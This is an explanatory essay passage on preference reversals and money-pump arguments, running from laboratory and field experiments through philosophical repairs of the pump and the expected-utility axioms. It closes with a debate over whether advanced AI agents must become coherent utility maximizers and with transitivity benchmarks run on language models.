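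Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for the chance of losing, but not far enough. This barely affects the P bet, which needs little adjustment, but it inflates the price of the $ bet. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the probabilities.

A preference reversal looks like a cycle if prices count as preferences. Someone who prices the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3 seems to prefer the $ bet to $4 and $4 to the P bet, yet chooses the P bet over the $ bet. But the first two preferences are inferred from prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested them by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum between their two prices. Braga (2003) gives the results for 620 reversals in *Preference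 Reversal*, a review of this research. The choices themselves formed a cycle in only 10 percent of them. In almost two thirds, people took the fixed sum over either bet, even though they had priced the $ bet above it. Their choices were transitive but conflicted with their price for the $ bet. Most preference reversals are therefore not evidence of the kind of cycle that Tversky reported in 1969.

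### One round of the pump with a student

A trader can still exploit a reversal if the person stands by both the choice and the prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview in which Lichtenstein demonstrated this to a male student after an experiment. The P bet won 400 points with probability 35/36 and otherwise lost 100, while the $ bet won 1,600 with probability 11/36 and otherwise lost 150. The student had chosen the P bet all three times, but had most recently priced it at 400 points and the $ bet at 550.

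When Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict, he found it "kind of strange" but saw no need to change anything, and he doubted that she could persuade him that it was irrational. She then proposed some trades. He agreed to pay 550 points for the $ bet, and then to exchange it for the P bet, which he called a sure thing. He remarked that he was losing money, but still agreed to sell her the P bet for 401 points, one more than the price he had set for it. He again held neither bet and had lost 149 points to her, and he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this.

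The student conceded that his answers were inconsistent and that he might change something, but he found it hard to say what. He wanted to keep his price for the P bet. He was willing to reconsider his price of 550 points for the $ bet, but when Lichtenstein told him that he would have to lower it to 399 or less, he objected that he would be doing so "just to make myself look rational" and that the bet was worth more to him. He briefly considered switching his choice to the $ bet, then admitted that he would not be happier playing it. Lichtenstein gave up. The trades took place only in conversation, and the student saw that he would lose points before the first round was over. He understood the argument, but none of his three answers seemed wrong to him on its own.

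Reversals also occur among gamblers who risk their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with 44 players, including seven local dealers. When the bets had a positive expected value, players who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 81 percent of the time. The researchers played or bought the bets as promised, but did not run a money pump.

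### Experiments that charged people for reversals

Four later experiments did make people pay. In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien had participants choose one bet from each of six pairs and price every bet, then do both again. They told some participants only that the experimenters might carry out any transactions that agreed with their answers. After the first run, these participants had to make one round of trades for every pair in which they had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. Someone who had chosen the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet at $5 had to buy the $ bet for $5, exchange it for the P bet, and sell that for $3. This took $2 from the person's initial $7.

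According to Braga, people who faced these trades averaged 2.42 reversals in the first run and 1.60 in the second. Among people who did not face them, the average fell from 1.89 to 1.68. The average gap between the two prices in a reversal shrank in both groups, from $3.27 to $1.77 with the trades and from $4.79 to $3.41 without them. The larger fall in reversals among people who faced the trades suggests that losing money had an effect, but that group started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other, so some of its improvement may be a return to a normal level.

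This also explains why *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig published online in 2015, describes the experiment differently. It reports that the trades cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 percent but did not make reversals less frequent. Averaging both runs and comparing the two groups gives roughly those figures, whereas the other method compares each group's first run with its second.

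In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made the penalty more obvious. Participants saw one pair of bets at a time, stated which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each, knowing they would have to trade on those terms. Anyone who reversed lost real money immediately and then faced the same pair again. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups that went through at most two transactions, and from 55 to 1 after three transactions in a group with no limit.

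People also applied what they had learned to new bets. Of the 83 participants whose answers Braga describes, 29 reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds of trades to stop. On the third and last pair, only one of the 40 people who had lost money on an earlier pair reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not. This contrast is more impressive because the people who had lost money were the ones who had shown a tendency to reverse.

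Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found a similar decline over a longer series. The reversal rate began at 33 percent, halved after three rounds of penalties and was below 5 percent after the ninth. Participants also made fewer reversals in hypothetical choices that carried no penalty, including ones about lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007) reported that only 2 of 54 participants still reversed after three rounds. Cherry and Shogren obtained similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking any money. Lichtenstein's explanation had worked less well on her student, though he had to justify answers he had already given, while Cherry and Shogren's participants went on to give new ones.

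Participants in the experiments by Berg and colleagues and by Chu and Chu faced real penalties, but they had to honour answers they had already given instead of deciding on each trade as it came. The experiments were therefore not money pumps in the full sense. Outside the laboratory, a person offered the $ bet for $5 could refuse to buy it.

### Learning to avoid losses

People who stop reversing under penalties may have worked out what they prefer, or they may only have learned which answers cost money. Chu and Chu's experiment cannot show which happened, because nobody played the bets. As Braga points out, participants' feelings about the bets therefore did not affect what they earned. They could avoid every loss by naming the same price for both bets.

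The way people became consistent also gives some reason for doubt. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's participants mostly kept their choices and lowered their stated values, mainly for the $ bet. This would make sense if they had been overpricing the $ bet and the penalties corrected the mistake. But Cherry and Shogren found that the penalties also lowered the prices people later put on other unlikely prizes, in tasks unrelated to reversals. Those lower prices might be more accurate, or people might have become wary of naming a high price for anything that resembled the bets on which they had lost money.

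Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that prices can keep falling after they agree with choices, which should not happen if experience simply uncovers consistent preferences. Their participants priced bets in repeated auctions, where nobody charged them for reversing. Moderate experience eliminated the usual reversal, but with more experience people began to make the opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet and putting a higher price on the P bet. People tended to lower their bids after a bad result, which would push down the price of the $ bet in particular because it usually loses. Arkes and colleagues note that Braga and colleagues traced the new reversals to a feature of their procedure, so other markets may not produce them.

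In another experiment with repeated markets and no penalties, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the gap between people's buying and selling prices died away but reversals did not. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, however, reanalyzed earlier experiments in *Preference Reversals* and concluded that when people earn most by answering truthfully, stable preferences with random errors are enough to explain the data. On that account, a trader who profits from a reversal under such incentives is profiting from a random error, not from inconsistent preferences.

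### Outside the laboratory

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for cases of people being turned into money pumps. They combined the terms "money pump" and "Dutch book" (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) with words for transitivity and intransitivity, and found 107 articles. They found no one in these articles who had been continually exploited through a cycle of choices among three or more options. A separate search on preference reversals produced 1,036 articles, but only the four experiments described above tested whether people lost anything by reversing their preferences.

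The search would be strong evidence that people resist money pumps if many of the 107 articles had described serious attempts to run one. The review does not report how many did, and a researcher can easily document cycles without offering any trades, as Tversky did. To run a money pump, an experimenter would first have to find one of the minority who choose in cycles and then find options on which that person does so. The result is still evidence against the idea that money pumps are a common and conspicuous danger. It does not show whether people are safe because they would refuse the trades, because they would change their minds after a loss, or because nobody offers them the trades.

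Loomes and colleagues suspect that the last of these matters a great deal. They argue that transparent money pumps occur in ordinary life mostly in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door. Such rules work whether or not a person's preferences are consistent. Professional traders do exploit inconsistent prices in financial markets, but this affects ordinary consumers only indirectly.

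A seller can profit from a cycle of preferences without leading a customer through the full cycle. Tversky imagined a customer who intends to buy the simplest version of a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem just as reasonable. Eventually the car has every accessory and costs $2,593. The customer might then prefer the simplest car, because the extras together are not worth $504 to them, even though each one seemed worth buying.

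These preferences form a cycle, but the story is not a full money pump. The customer has paid $504 and received accessories with a total list price of $504. To complete the pump, the salesman would have to take back the equipped car and supply the simple one for a refund of less than $504. If the customer accepted $490, they would have the car they first wanted and be $14 poorer. Tversky's story, which he offered as an illustration and not as a record of a real sale, stops before this last trade. The salesman already profits by choosing the order of the offers and stopping at the most expensive car. Tversky similarly noted that if an employer with cyclic preferences compares job applicants two at a time, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job.

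Economists have also estimated how much money a trader could extract from real shoppers. An example from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, with coffee and butter standing in for their two unnamed goods, shows the method:

| | Price of coffee | Price of butter | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 butter | $5 | $4 |
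| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffee, 1 butter | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper could afford either basket and buys the more expensive one. No stable utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases. A trader who sold the shopper the chosen basket for $5 each week and bought the other for $4 would make $2 over the two weeks and end with the same stock of coffee and butter as at the start.

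*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) applied this idea to two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found inconsistent purchases in 396 of them. A trader could typically have extracted around 6 percent of spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Nobody extracted this money. The paper calls the trader "a fictional character", who would have needed to know in advance what each household would buy at each set of prices. The researchers could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices produced the inconsistencies, though they acknowledge that their test tends to miss genuine violations.

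Choices that let a trader extract money are not always irrational. Lanier and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. A trader who took the opposite side would lose $2 in the first period and gain $4 in the second. But buying more at the higher price makes sense if the goods are festive and the second period is the holiday season. Echenique and colleagues' measure would not count this case, because it includes only purchases that no single utility function can explain. They also found no link between inconsistency and seasonal peaks in demand.

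Consumers can also lose money in a market without having inconsistent preferences. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, analyze people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one previous buyer and copying the purchase if it turned out well. Suppose buyers gain $1 with probability .9 and lose $20 with probability .1. Nine out of ten such people will see a winner and buy, although buyers lose $1.10 on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can be exploited through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their result is theoretical, and the buyers in the model lose money because they judge the lottery from a single case.

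## What the evidence means for the argument that rational agents maximize utility

Arkes and colleagues found no case of a trader repeatedly exploiting someone through a cycle of choices. But according to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the argument needs only a possible situation in which someone with cyclic preferences, who is otherwise rational and knows every offer in advance, pays for something they could have kept for free. The experiments are relevant to the argument's premises about how people behave, but some of its premises are about how people ought to behave.

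### The premises of the money pump

The argument starts with an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Some people probably fit this description, although researchers dispute how many. A cycle in someone's majority choices, like that of Jim's adviser, is not enough to show that they fit it.

The argument also assumes that the agent accepts every trade that brings it something it prefers. Lichtenstein's student did so in conversation, but the experiments with real penalties provide little evidence about this premise, because their rules usually fixed the trades in advance.

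Next, the agent must be willing to pay. Gustafsson reasons that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, so some small fee will leave the preference intact. If even the smallest coin is too much, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment. Tversky's data don't settle whether this premise is true. Subjects had to choose between gambles a and b even if they thought the difference was not worth a cent, and they might have used the prize to break the tie.

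The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed until the last trade, but most people who lost money through preference reversals soon changed their answers. Gustafsson does not accept this as a defence of cycles. He argues that if people have to give up a cycle to stop losing money, the argument against the cycle has succeeded. Preferences that drift for unrelated reasons, however, do violate the assumption.

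Finally, the argument assumes that it is irrational to end up with the same option and less money. No experiment on choices can test this assumption. Gustafsson points out that money has no special role, and that someone who does not care about having more of it can lose it without being irrational. The fee can be anything the agent values, and it can be any size, because the sign of irrationality is that the agent gives up something it values for an option it could have kept.

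### Foresight and the repaired pumps

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected that people who see what is coming may refuse to trade. Suppose someone owns x and prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. A trader announces three offers: y for x, then z for y, then x for z plus a small fee. The owner can work backwards from the last offer. They would accept it, so taking z means ending up with x and less money. They would rather have y. They therefore either refuse to trade at all or, as Gustafsson calculates, take y for free and stop there, and they lose nothing either way.

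Wlodek Rabinowicz changed the scheme so that the trader repeats any refused offer, up to three offers in all. Refusing no longer guarantees keeping x, and someone who reasons backwards from the last choice accepts all three trades. But this person must assume that they would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson doubts that assumption, as does Dougherty in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014).

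Gustafsson prefers a sequence that he and Rabinowicz published in 2020, in which the fee comes first. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

| Offer to the owner of x | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small fee and keep x | x, less the fee | z | Accept |
| 2. Swap x for z | z | y | Accept |
| 3. Swap x for y | y | x | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, the owner would take y, because they prefer it to x. At the second, they are therefore choosing between z and y, and would take z. At the first, they are choosing between z and x less the fee, and they pay because they prefer the latter. They could have kept x without paying by refusing all three offers. Because the owner accepts the first offer, the argument needs no assumption about how they would reason after a mistake.

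One objection is that paying is sensible, since the owner cannot force their later self to turn down y. Gustafsson agrees, but says the preference cycle creates this problem. Another objection is that the owner could resolve at the start to refuse everything. Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so an earlier plan is no reason to turn down something better now. People who think a rational agent can bind itself by a plan will reject this step, and therefore the repaired argument.

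Real people may avoid losing money because they are shortsighted. Someone who judges each offer by itself will refuse to pay for x, refuse z because they prefer x, and accept y. They lose nothing in this sequence, although the simple pump would work on them. A trader therefore has to know both what a customer prefers and how far ahead they look.

Dougherty's pump works without this knowledge. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and a fee, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. Each swap gives her a pint she prefers to the one she gives up, whether or not she accepts the others. If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each flavor, but less money.

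This argument applies only if Jones's preferences between flavours do not depend on what else is in her freezer and accepting one trade does not affect her other decisions. It does not apply to Mr. S., because he can hold only one academic post at a time. Dougherty admits he sees no way to extend it to such cases.

### What people's cycles can refute

The claim that cyclic preferences are irrational is normative, so finding people who have them does not refute it, just as finding mistakes in addition does not refute arithmetic. Most of Tversky's participants endorsed transitivity even though they had violated it. Tversky also cites MacCrimmon's 1965 dissertation on business executives as evidence that people tend to change their choices to fit the principle when they are shown their own cycles. This suggests many people accept the norm, though it does not prove the norm is correct.

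The experiments count against the descriptive claim that people have no cyclic preferences. Even by the lower estimates, a small minority of people have cyclic preferences among Tversky's gambles. A transitive theory may still describe most people's choices well.

A third claim is that losses will push agents towards consistency. The experiments with penalties support this for preference reversals but did not test it on cycles. Arkes and colleagues themselves caution that a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people does not show it is harmless, since researchers may have assumed the harm without looking for it, or failed to publish null results.

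### When breaking the rule may be reasonable

Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, yet doubted that his participants were irrational. He thought that any judgement of their rationality had to consider how hard the options are to evaluate and how often people make errors when evaluating them. A rule that sometimes produces cycles could serve a person better than a transitive rule that is laborious and unreliable. For example, choosing the larger prize between two neighbouring gambles gives up at most about 12 cents of expected winnings, and for widely spaced gambles the semiorder switches to the probability of winning.

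People who use an approximate rule to choose between options assume, in Tversky's words, that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods." Tversky designed his experiments to take advantage of them, and a good car salesman does the same with a list of accessories. Tversky's defence of these rules also doesn't refute the normative claim that rational agents maximize utility. He describes the rules as approximations to a person's "true preference", which may be transitive even if the choices the rules produce are not.

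Arkes and colleagues go further and reject coherence, meaning consistency with formal rules such as transitivity, as a general standard of rationality. They would judge decisions by how well they serve a person's goals in a particular environment. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does, has coherent beliefs that are dangerously wrong. In one study of 125 academics, mostly economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with their accuracy. Defenders of the money-pump argument can accept both examples, because they hold that coherence is necessary for rationality, not that it is sufficient.

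An example that Arkes and colleagues take from the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer challenges the idea that coherence is even necessary. An animal uses one unit of energy in each period of the winter, can store up to 40 units, and dies if it runs out. It can forage in three kinds of patch:

| Patch | Chance of finding two units of energy | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
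| Safe | 50% | 0 |
| Fair | 55% | 0.001% |
| Rich | 75% | 0.001% |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses the fair patch over the safe one, the rich over the fair, and the safe over the rich. The cycle arises because the patch it does not choose now remains available later. If the rich patch is the fallback, the animal can avoid predators now and build up energy quickly if it runs low. The fair patch is a much worse fallback. Ignoring the 40-unit limit, an animal that starts with 15 units has about a 5 percent chance of eventually starving if it always uses the fair patch, compared with one in 14 million if it always uses the rich patch.

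The best reply is that the animal never faces the same option twice. Choosing the safe patch now with the rich patch in reserve differs from choosing it with the fair patch in reserve. Once the options include these differences, the animal's preferences are transitive and it is maximizing one number, its chance of survival. But anyone could explain away any cycle by describing the options in enough detail, so Gustafsson allows a distinction between outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. The animal's distinction easily meets this condition, but it is less clear which of the distinctions people draw also meet it.

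Butler and Blavatskyy (2020), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, defend some cycles in choices between risky options. Their case rests on the fact that "likely to turn out better than" is not always a transitive relation. Suppose three lotteries each give equal chances of three prizes:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| L | $2, $4, $9 |
| M | $1, $6, $8 |
| N | $3, $5, $7 |

If someone draws independently from each lottery, L pays more than M in five of the nine possible combinations, M pays more than N in five of nine, and N pays more than L in five of nine. Someone who always prefers the lottery that will probably pay more therefore prefers L to M, M to N, and N to L. These preferences form a cycle, and the person has a clear reason for each of them.

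However, a trader can exploit this person. The owner of L would pay 50 cents to swap it for N, 50 cents to swap N for M, and 50 cents to get L back, ending up $1.50 poorer. The fee never changes which lottery is more likely to pay more, because the prizes always differ by at least a dollar. A person who follows this rule also ignores how much more one lottery pays than another, which matters to anyone who intends to spend the money.

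Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and looked for cycles in people's choices. A reanalysis of their data appears to contradict both transitive utility models and the rule of choosing the more probable winner, so the participants' cycles do not seem to come from that rule, which would have justified them.

### From transitivity to expected utility

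People can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, independence, continuity and transitivity, which is the only one Tversky's experiments tested.

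Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) illustrates how this can fail. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would now prefer the egg and the dollar, so this person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Tversky's subjects had to choose one gamble from each pair, so if someone chose each gamble half the time, the data could not show whether they had a gap, were indifferent, or had a preference that kept changing. An experimenter could look for a gap by adding a few cents to one gamble and checking whether the person now reliably chose it.

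Independence requires that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third lottery does not change the preference. Many people violate this axiom without any cycle. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a version of a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But most prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires

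u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

while the second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), which reverses the inequality.

A trader can exploit this pattern too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing or plays for one of the first two prizes, and a switch, initially set to the $1 million prize, determines which prize that is. Before the toss, the person pays the trader a penny to change the switch to the chance of $5 million. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to change it back.

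Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* distinguishes schemes that exploit violations of independence from money pumps that exploit cyclic preferences. A cycle returns everyone to the starting position, so the trader can begin again at once, but a scheme of the first kind needs a new lottery each time. Armstrong adds that people do abandon these axioms and are "only moderately exploited."

Continuity rules out treating one outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a better prize. Gustafsson finds no true money pump against people who violate continuity. They may pay a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but they do avoid the risk in return. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. If the case for completeness fails, both arguments lose a premise.

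### Predicting what advanced AI agents will do

Some researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility must be using a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. He therefore expects by default that a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look from outside like an expected utility maximizer. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but suggests that humans might be unable to see the mistakes a very capable system still makes. He describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist, not as proofs.

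Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. An agent with preferential gaps could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it foresees the trades, so the policy does not protect agents with cyclic preferences.

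Critics reply that combining a money pump against cyclic preferences with the complete class theorem yields a coherence theorem after all. Thornley answers that ruling out cycles does not establish full transitivity, and that the policy blocks the money pumps meant to establish completeness. Another reply is that the policy is a demanding form of consistency, so agents that follow it may behave much like utility maximizers, depending on how many gaps there are in their preferences. The assumption of foresight is also open to challenge, since an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may find that the policy conflicts with its preferences.

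Thornley quotes Yudkowsky as proposing an exercise in which a reader takes "an agent, including a human" that seems to violate expected utility and works out how to pump money from it. Designing a money pump is much easier than running one, and philosophers have questioned whether advanced AI agents would need to be immune to them. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, yet such companies survive in competitive markets. Such immunity doesn't protect against fraud or threats, and the computation it requires could be used for other abilities. Competition may therefore make AI agents consistent mainly in situations where others are likely to exploit them. The human evidence fits this prediction, since people learned quickly when reversals cost them money and otherwise seem to manage without consistent preferences.

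Researchers have also given Tversky's gambles to language models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama models on five sets of gambles, three based on Tversky's, and checked the choices against both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. Violations were rare. One small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, accounted for seven of the eleven and was the only model to violate both conditions at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used other choices, including moral dilemmas, and a stricter condition. If x is usually chosen over y, and y over z, then x must be chosen over z at least as often as x is over y and as y is over z. Every combination of model and data set violated this condition significantly, but choices can violate it without forming any majority cycle. Several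 rankings predicted the models' choices better than one, which makes the models resemble Jim's adviser more than Mr. S.
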